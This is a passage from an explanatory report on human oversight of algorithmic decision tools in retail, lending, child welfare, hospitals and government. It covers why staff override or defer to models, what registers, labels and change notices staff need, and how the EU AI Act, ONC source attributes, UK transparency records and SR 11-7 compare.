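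Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they received a recommendation from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

The allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the readable rule's. Where the two models performed about equally well, the allocators' overrides of the readable rule led shops to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and earn less.

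DeStefano and colleagues call the main reason "overconfident troubleshooting". An allocator gets a surprising recommendation from a rule she can read, works out a story about how the rule arrived at it, and overrides it because she believes that she understands the situation better than she does. Suppose the rule gives last week's sales a weight of 50 percent, the week before 30 percent and the week before that 20 percent. A shop sold 4, 6 and 20 handbags in those weeks, so the rule forecasts:

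0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.8

In this invented case, the allocator sees that the week with 20 sales accounts for about half of the forecast. She remembers that the shop had a window display that week, so she sends five bags instead of eight. The display may explain the high sales, but the shop may have sold only four and six bags afterwards because it had hardly any left, in which case five is too few. With the opaque model, she would not have seen the 20 and so could not have discounted it.

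The interviews suggested a second reason. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and this reassured them when they were uncertain. Other workers also take cues from their peers. In a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023), ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow advice on where to drive when other drivers were doing something else, or when the advice contradicted their own experience.

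Because of the colleagues' involvement, the experiment can't show that readability alone caused the overrides. The two models also used different data, and a sensible allocator has reason to depart from a rule that leaves out promotions and holidays, just as the pharmacist has reason to depart from one that leaves out the wards' plans. The apartment-price experiments are a cleaner test of readability because all participants saw the same predictions, and those participants showed no general tendency to follow a readable model more closely. The fashion study is still useful evidence that real staff make needless, costly overrides and that knowing a rule can give them the confidence to do so.

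### When overriding prices and orders pays

The clothing chain Zara piloted a system that recommended clearance prices, and managers who followed its advice raised clearance revenue by almost 6 percent, according to IESE Business School. Zara then introduced the system worldwide, and managers began to ignore it. Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca of IESE and Felipe Caro of UCLA studied the managers' decisions over seven clearance campaigns.

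The journal *Management Science* has since published 39 papers on how people work with algorithms. Its *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites a 2023 paper by Caro and Saez de Tejada Cuenca as evidence that a better interface can make people less reluctant to use an algorithm. It also summarises a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain, in which Kesavan and colleagues (2025) found that letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the chain's stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92 percent on average.

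These people changed an input and let the algorithm calculate the order, much as the pharmacist did when she entered 200 units a day into a what-if tool. That may have limited the damage from bad arithmetic, though the experiment did not compare this approach with overriding the order directly. The gains were largest for products with high margins, large suppliers or little sales history. A model that learns from past sales has the least data on products in the last group, so human knowledge can add more.

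People don't reliably limit their interventions to such cases. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied people who overrode prices set by an algorithm, and found that these interventions vary widely in quality and can reduce profits. The losses came especially from interventions whose poor results were predictable, so a firm might be able to send those for a second opinion and leave the rest alone.

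Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in another paper from the special issue, offer an explanation for both kinds of mistake. They found that people tend to settle at a fixed point between their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they know anything that the algorithm doesn't. For example, an allocator who always goes halfway will send a shop 80 coats if she expects it to sell 100 and the algorithm forecasts 60. If her estimate is higher because of a local festival that the algorithm leaves out, and the festival really will sell 40 more coats, she has sent 20 too few. If it is higher only because of a feeling, and the algorithm is right, she has sent 20 too many.

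Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency, because it helped them recognise when their own information was new. This result comes from experiments on predicting demand, so it is better evidence about cause than the fashion study but less direct about shops. It also fits what happened at the hotline, where a screener could make better use of a fact about the family if she knew whether the score already reflected it.

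### Loan officers and the yellow light

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how people in Germany take part in automated decisions about consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers, regulators and staff at the credit-scoring agency Schufa.

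The lenders' systems give their advice as a traffic light. Green means the officer should generally approve the loan, and red means the officer should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently.

The staff knew the system existed, but many misunderstood how it was built. People who worked closely with it called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. This matters for intervention because an officer who thinks the system has learned from thousands of borrowers may assume it has detected something about an unusual applicant, when nobody wrote a rule for that applicant's situation.

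One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was easily enough to cover the gap. But the system had no way to account for this and treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan only because an employee handled the whole application by hand.

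The yellow light might not help the retiring man. It signals that the system's data don't settle the decision, but in his case the relevant fact never reached the system. According to the adviser, the system would always turn him down. An officer who looks closely only at yellow-light cases would therefore miss him, so officers need to know what the application form can't record as well as when the data don't settle a decision.

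Human discretion also had drawbacks. The same adviser described colleagues who refuse a sound business customer because the bank once lost money on another firm in that industry. Under a rule based on figures, that loss would not count against the new applicant.

Züger and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that staff misunderstand these systems and that lenders let them make exceptions. But the researchers did not count overrides or check how the loans turned out, so the study doesn't show how often the exceptions were right, or whether staff who understood the system better made better ones. Interviewees insisted that people make the decisions, but they had an obvious interest in thinking so.

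Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loans comes closer to testing transparency. Evaluators worked with an algorithm under four arrangements, which differed in how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw its rationale. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people and algorithm together did better than either alone in all four, so evaluators could add something useful without seeing the rationale. They added most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it for that reason.

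### Why staff accept output they think is wrong

An operator can know that an output is wrong and still accept it. The EDPS analysed this problem in a 2025 list of mistaken assumptions about human oversight, and adopted four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs the information to judge the system's decisions, which is the only condition that concerns knowledge. The other three are a way to override the system, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

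Even the second is harder to meet than it sounds. The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a potentially misleading assumption. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

**Authority.** Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the group, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, so we can't separate the effects of missing authority from those of missing knowledge. Still, a better explanation of the algorithm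 would not have given advisers permission to make changes their managers had forbidden.

The position in Allegheny was less clear. Allegheny County DHS (2024) states that screeners always have the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider judgement. Yet staff told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings at which analysts discussed how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but in some months they felt they had exceeded it. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement. The county and its staff may both be right, since staff can formally have discretion and still think it unwise to use it.

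**Time.** The Polish advisers also had excessive workloads. Overriding a system usually takes longer than agreeing with it, because the operator has to find the reason and often write it down. Allegheny required a written explanation for overriding the mandatory label, which the designers intended to make staff stop and think. Staff found it tedious, and some may have accepted a score to avoid writing one. The requirement adds work only when staff disagree, so it discourages good overrides as well as bad ones.

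**Blame.** The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate because the system could later turn out to have been right. A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a supervisor is 80 percent sure that a family with a mandatory label needs no investigation. If she orders a needless one, a caseworker complains, which costs her 1 unit of trouble. If she declines and is mistaken, a child may come to harm and she has to answer for it, which costs her 20. The numbers are invented, but the average costs to her are:

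order the investigation: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

decline it: 0.2 × 20 = 4

She will order it unless she is more than 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent, sure. Some of this caution is proper, because the harm to the child would be real, but blame that depends on the score distorts her decision. If the tool had shown a low score, she could have defended the same mistake by pointing to the score. Like Rosemary with her pension fund, she is safer agreeing with the system even when she has good reasons not to.

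German lenders create similar pressures. Züger and colleagues report that staff may be less willing to depart from the system's advice if they fear serious consequences for a wrong decision. Pay can raise or lower that willingness. An officer whose bonus depends on the total amount lent has more reason to take risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts.

Allegheny's staff could send comments on doubtful scores through the tool. They said they rarely got a useful reply, and one supervisor usually got no acknowledgement. Some replies only explained why the score was right, and some staff gave up commenting. Staff also discussed the tool's behaviour critically with each other less often than before. The screeners therefore lacked a way to learn which of their overrides had been sound. Faults probably also became harder for the developers to find, since a comment such as "this family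 has a long history and a score of 3" can be a sign that a database is wrongly returning zeros.

Some operators don't intervene because their employer rewards something other than catching errors. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, and the EDPS says they had the power and the understanding to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, so many staff approved them without proper review, which harmed the people who received wrong ones.

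The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An explanation that reveals a bias may not lead people with those priorities to intervene.

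## What organisations must build and what rules require

An employer who wants staff to catch a model's mistakes must give them the authority and time to do so, which do not come with the software. Staff also need information, which is easier to provide because a specification can list exactly what the software must show. No single standard includes all the items below. They are based on the gaps in knowledge that caused problems in the cases and experiments so far.

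| | What staff get | Who supplies it | How it goes out of date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A register of models, and a label on what each model produces | The supplier for bought software, in-house developers for the rest | An update adds a model, or somebody switches one off | Upkeep, and a few words on the screen |
| Coverage | A flag on each case the model skipped or nobody has tested it on | IT staff for skipped cases, the supplier and employer for tests | The cases change | Attention, and the risk that cheats learn where the gaps are |
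| Structure | Half a page on the model's inputs, aim and omissions | The developer, with an editor who does the job | The supplier releases a new version | Trade secrets and gaming |
| Implications | A projection for the case, and a notice when the model will behave differently | The software for projections, the developer and an experienced operator for notices | The projection's assumptions stop being true | Screen space, and notices that nobody reads |

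### A register and a label

A register entry for the pharmacy's reordering rule would give the rule's name and version, what it decides, which drugs it covers, where its orders appear and who answers questions about it. It would also explain how to stop the rule and who places the orders while it is off. Staff need that last item most when the stock database has just failed, so somebody should keep a copy outside the database.

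The organisation has to decide what counts as a model. If it lists only sophisticated software, it will leave out the reordering rule, just as an aircraft maker would have left out MCAS. It is safer to define a model by its effect, so the register should include anything that changes what happens to a case, or the order in which staff see cases, without a person making that choice each time.

Boeing had plenty of records of MCAS, but pilots were not told about it, so a register alone does not inform operators. They also need a label, which can be short. If software sorted the whole fraud queue, one line at the top is enough. If software placed some drug orders and colleagues placed others, each order needs its own label. A shortlist of job applicants also needs a number, such as "software removed 212 of 240 applications".

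Labels reveal very little that anyone could exploit, because knowing that a score exists does not help a person change it. So even an organisation with good reasons to keep a formula secret rarely has a good reason to hide the model from its own staff.

Registers become inaccurate without anyone noticing. A program can compare the register with the labels every night and alert the owner if a label has no entry, or if a listed model has produced no output for a month. The second check would also catch models that someone muted without telling colleagues.

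### Finding models that nobody listed

Many organisations would struggle to fill in the register because they have some models that nobody decided to acquire. A model may come with payroll software, arrive in an update or develop from a spreadsheet.

American banks have had to deal with this for longer than most. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance under the reference SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. It asked each bank to put one party in charge of an inventory for the whole firm, covering models in use, in development and recently retired. The entry for a model was to include:

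- its purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use
- its inputs and outputs, and where the inputs come from
- whether it was working properly and when somebody last updated it
- who developed and checked it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid

Under the guidance, the same principles applied to bought models, and banks were to ask vendors for evidence about a product's design and intended use. Recording how a bank actually uses a model is especially valuable, because a score it bought to sort files may now be blocking payments.

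The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, as OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded. The new letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A blog post, My Daily Executive's *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), says it also leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rules, which would exclude something like the pharmacy's formula. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC),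 as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The inventory in SR 11-7 is still a good pattern to copy.

Purchasing is the easiest place to look for unlisted models. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that the British government added compliance with its algorithm-transparency rules to the checks on departments' digital spending. This catches new purchases but may miss an update to software the department already owns, so the buyer should ask the supplier about models again at every major update. The buyer should ask "What in this product scores, ranks, filters, forecasts or blocks anything?" because a supplier asked only about AI could truthfully answer that a stock system contains none.

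Staff can also work backwards from results. For example, they can take twenty of yesterday's drug orders and trace each one to either a person who remembers choosing it or a piece of software. A pharmacist who believes a colleague in purchasing chose the orders would learn from one telephone call that software did.

A model can also gain users its owners don't know about. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls them "undeclared consumers". For example, one team saves a score in a shared database, and another team starts using it without telling anyone. When the first team adjusts the score, it also changes the second team's decisions. Database access logs can show who reads the score.

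Two separate searches also give a rough idea of how many models are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the purchasing search finds 40 models, the search through results finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The purchasing search found 24 of the other search's 30 models, or 80 percent. If it found 80 percent of all models too, then:

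estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

found so far = 40 + 30 − 24 = 46

About four models are missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but they probably aren't, because both are likely to miss an old spreadsheet on somebody's laptop. Four is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Flagging the cases a model missed

A separate program has to identify the patients who have no sepsis score by comparing the ward's patient list with the list of results. It should also show why each score is missing, for example "no blood pressure reading since 02:00". The hospital's IT staff have to build this program, because the supplier of the score doesn't know who is on the ward.

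Cases that the model did handle need a flag only if they fall outside the range in which somebody has tested it. The supplier knows which patients it used for testing, but only the hospital can find out whether the score works on its own patients. Test results become less reliable as the patients change, and one warning of this is a rise in the share of cases outside the tested range. If that share was 2 percent in January and is 9 percent in June, the hospital should test again without waiting for the annual review. Some changes leave the inputs looking normal, and the hospital can detect those only by checking outcomes.

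Checking flags takes staff time, and managers should plan for it. In the office with 10,000 documents a day, checking the detector's 585 flags at half a minute each would take staff almost five hours a day. The office could reduce this by flagging only documents that would trigger a payment.

Information about coverage is also the easiest for outsiders to abuse. If claims below 500 euros skip the fraud score, anyone who finds out can file several claims for 490 euros each. Caseworkers need to know the limit, since they are the only check on those claims, but the public version of the register can leave it out. Some caseworkers may leak it, but the office can reduce the damage by scoring a random sample of small claims.

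### An account of the model that stays current

The written account should fit on half a page. It should list the model's inputs, its aim, the relevant facts it leaves out and, for a learned model, the outcome its developers trained it to predict. The omissions deserve the most care because they let a person see when she has information the model lacks, such as ward plans or promotions. In the demand-forecasting experiments, knowing this helped people use such information sensibly.

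A developer can draft the account of how the model makes decisions, but someone who does the job should edit it. The organisation can test the account by asking two members of staff to read it and predict what the model will do with five real cases, including one the model handles badly. If they can't, the account needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

Accounts go out of date when someone changes the model without updating the text, as some staff beliefs about welfare records did at the Allegheny hotline. To help prevent this, the release process can block installation of version 7 until there is an account marked version 7. Somebody in a hurry could change only the number, so the five-case test is worth repeating after large changes to the model.

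The strongest objection to disclosure is that people may game the model by changing inputs to get the score they want. This fear led the hotline's designers to tell staff so little. The risk is high for inputs that these people can alter and nobody checks, and low for inputs that come from a court record or a barcode scanner. An organisation can therefore describe all the inputs, withhold exact weights for the few that staff type in, and review cases in which somebody changed an entry after seeing the score.

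Secrecy also worked less well at the hotline than its designers had hoped, because staff experimented with the tool anyway. As a result, screeners could influence the score somewhat but could not interpret it reliably.

Suppliers have a separate reason for secrecy, which is that competitors might copy their models. That risk is a reasonable ground for withholding the weights or code, but a much weaker one for withholding the aim, inputs or test results, which a buyer needs to decide whether the product suits the job.

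Most of the account should stay off the screen people use to make decisions. Crowded screens seem to have made people in the apartment-price experiments worse at spotting odd cases, and students who could choose a fuller display usually didn't. The decision screen should keep only the line about omissions, and staff can read the full account in training and return to it after something surprises them.

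### Projections and notices of change

A system should show each projection with the assumption behind it. "200 left on Friday if the wards use 125 a day" takes hardly more space than "200 left on Friday", and a pharmacist who knows that the wards now use 200 a day can see at once that the projection is wrong.

Notices of change are harder to write, because what changed in the software is not what staff need to know. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier shortens the rule's average from 28 days to 14. A typical release note would state exactly that. To see what it means, take the same doubling of demand from 100 to 200 units a day, where the reorder point has to rise from 700 to 1,000 before deliveries arrive in time. After *d* days of higher demand, for the first 14 days:

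new reorder point = 700 + 500 × *d* ÷ 14

The new version reaches 1,000 after 8.4 days, while the old one took 16.8. Staff used to order early until day 17 and should now stop at day 9. One drawback is that if demand falls back after one busy week, the reorder point is now 250 units too high for a week before it starts to come down, instead of 125 too high for three weeks. This hardly matters for a painkiller but could matter for a drug that expires quickly.

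A useful notice would tell staff that the rule now catches up in nine days and that, after a short busy spell, it will overstock more but for less time. Without this notice, experienced staff are the most likely to make mistakes, because they have learned the old timing.

Nobody can work out the effect of an update to a learned model this way. The developer can instead run last month's cases through both versions and list those that come out differently. Suppose a new fraud model disagrees with the old one on 200 of 10,000 claims, and caseworkers find that the new version is right on 140 of them and the old one on 60:

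gain in accuracy = (140 − 60) ÷ 10,000 = 0.8 percentage points

The supplier will naturally advertise the gain, so the notice to caseworkers needs to cover the 60 new errors. If 45 of them involve people who recently changed banks, that belongs in the first line. Checking 200 claims takes a few days, but even an unchecked list of disagreements would show staff where to be careful.

To do all this, the buyer needs the new version before it goes live. Software that updates itself over the internet doesn't provide that, so the buyer has to negotiate for advance notice and a test copy. Staff who get irrelevant notices every week will miss an important one, such as the notice about bank accounts, so the buyer should notify them only of changes that affect what they ought to do and record the rest in the register.

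### What the EU's AI Act will require

An organisation can do much of this itself but depends on suppliers for the rest, and the law partly determines what they must hand over. The EU's AI Act has the widest scope of the rules compared here. In the Act, the supplier is a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". "Operator" means any business in the chain, so the term does not cover the pilot or caseworker.

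Three articles of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most for high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover its performance for particular groups and the data it needs. They must also describe any changes the provider planned before the first approval and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. These requirements cover a good deal of structure and the general part of coverage, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require a flag on an individual case or notice of which decisions an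 update will alter.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An instruction manual kept by a manager would not be enough to meet this article, though the Act does not specify what the display should contain.

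Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The requirement for authority is important because Poland's employment advisers had it formally but not always in practice.

These duties can leave out the hiring manager who receives a shortlist. Article 26 requires deployers to tell job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and requires employers to tell workers when they will be subject to such a system. But if the company assigns oversight to its human resources department, none of the three articles expressly requires it to tell the hiring manager that software has removed most of the applications, though she might find out from the notice to applicants.

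None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One purpose was to give companies time to obtain technical standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

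Regardless of any delay, the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Staff misunderstood both the pharmacy's formula and the German lenders' traffic lights, yet the formula would fall outside the Act, and so might the traffic lights if they follow fixed rules, as the lenders' managers maintained.

### American hospitals and the end of source attributes

The United States came closest to giving people access to information about the learned models they use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme for patient-record software, issued a rule requiring developers to provide "source attributes" (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with certified software has had to give users access to 31 such facts about the tool. According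 to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

At the end of 2025, the office proposed to abolish both duties. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, argued that most clinicians have neither the time nor the technical background to use the information during care. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute, or that the duty had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm. The office also accepted developers' complaint that the duty bound them but not other technology companies selling similar tools, and it cited a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

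The argument about clinicians is plausible. A nurse with a deteriorating patient won't read 31 facts, and the experiments with labels suggest that average accuracy figures wouldn't help her much if she did. But the office took the argument from a letter by the software developers' association, which wanted the duty removed. The lack of public evidence is also less significant than it sounds, because hospitals had had the information for less than a year and had no particular reason to publish how often anyone opened it. The office had estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it abandoned that estimate in the first year.

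Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, some pointed out that the real readers are the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This objection is strong, since those teams have time to read the attributes and can refuse to buy. The office went ahead with the removal, though it scaled back other cuts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) reports that the office had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that it eventually dropped 14.

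ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. GAO's letter to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the effective date. As of early December, the duties therefore remain in force for about three more weeks.

After that, a hospital will have to ask for the information in its contracts. *Nonalgorithmic* recommends requiring the 31 attributes in every purchase and again at every update, and keeping a record of each output that staff override. The 2024 rule is a reasonable template for that record. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule's feedback function exports the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the place and any comment.

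Such records can be revealing. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that screens requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and after clinicians had reviewed the rest the total was 84 percent:

share of the rest that clinicians approved = (84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) = 58 percent

A hospital with figures like these would know that its reviewers were doing far more than confirming the software's output. It still wouldn't know how many of the AI's decisions were mistakes, because software may pass a request to a clinician when it is only unsure. The hospital could find out from a log that recorded "refused" and "unsure" separately.

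### Public records in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a template about a tool, and the government publishes the record on its website. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which organisations and tools must have a record, and how to protect sensitive information. This is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. A minister's answer of February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), describes the scope as tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A good register needs to select tools by their effects, and this scope comes close to that because it depends on what a tool does.

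Publication of records was slow at first and then sped up. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* counted 125 records and reported that central departments had met a target to publish one for every tool they had identified by March 2025. Meeting the target doesn't show how many tools departments missed, because it covers only those they had found.

A benefits caseworker could look up the record for a tool in her office, and would probably learn its purpose and roughly how it works. But the template is mainly for the public. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records improved public understanding and trust, according to its page *Working in the open*. That is a separate question from whether they help the civil servants who use the tools. They could well do so, at very little cost, if departments linked to each record from the screen where the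 tool's output appears.

### How far the information travels

| | Presence | Coverage | Structure | Implications | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, for the staff who oversee the system | In general terms, with no flag per case | Partly | Partly: help with interpreting output, and changes planned in advance | To the employer, then to the staff it assigns to oversight |
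| US source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Yes, for predictive tools that come with certified software | In general terms: intended patients and known limits | Largely | Hardly | Into the software, where users can open it |
| UK transparency records | Yes, for tools that departments have identified | Hardly | In outline | No | To a public website |
| US bank guidance SR 11-7 (rescinded April 2026) | Yes, in the bank's inventory | Restrictions on use | Inputs, outputs and purpose | Hardly | To managers, the bank's own checkers and supervisors |

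None of these rules expressly requires a screen to show the operator that the model skipped the current case, or that last night's update will change the result, so the employer has to arrange for both.

They also differ from the 2020 US aviation law, which requires the flight manual that pilots train with to cover automatic systems. Aviation has an advantage because a regulator already approves the manual. A benefits office has no equivalent document, and its staff may learn how their software works from colleagues.
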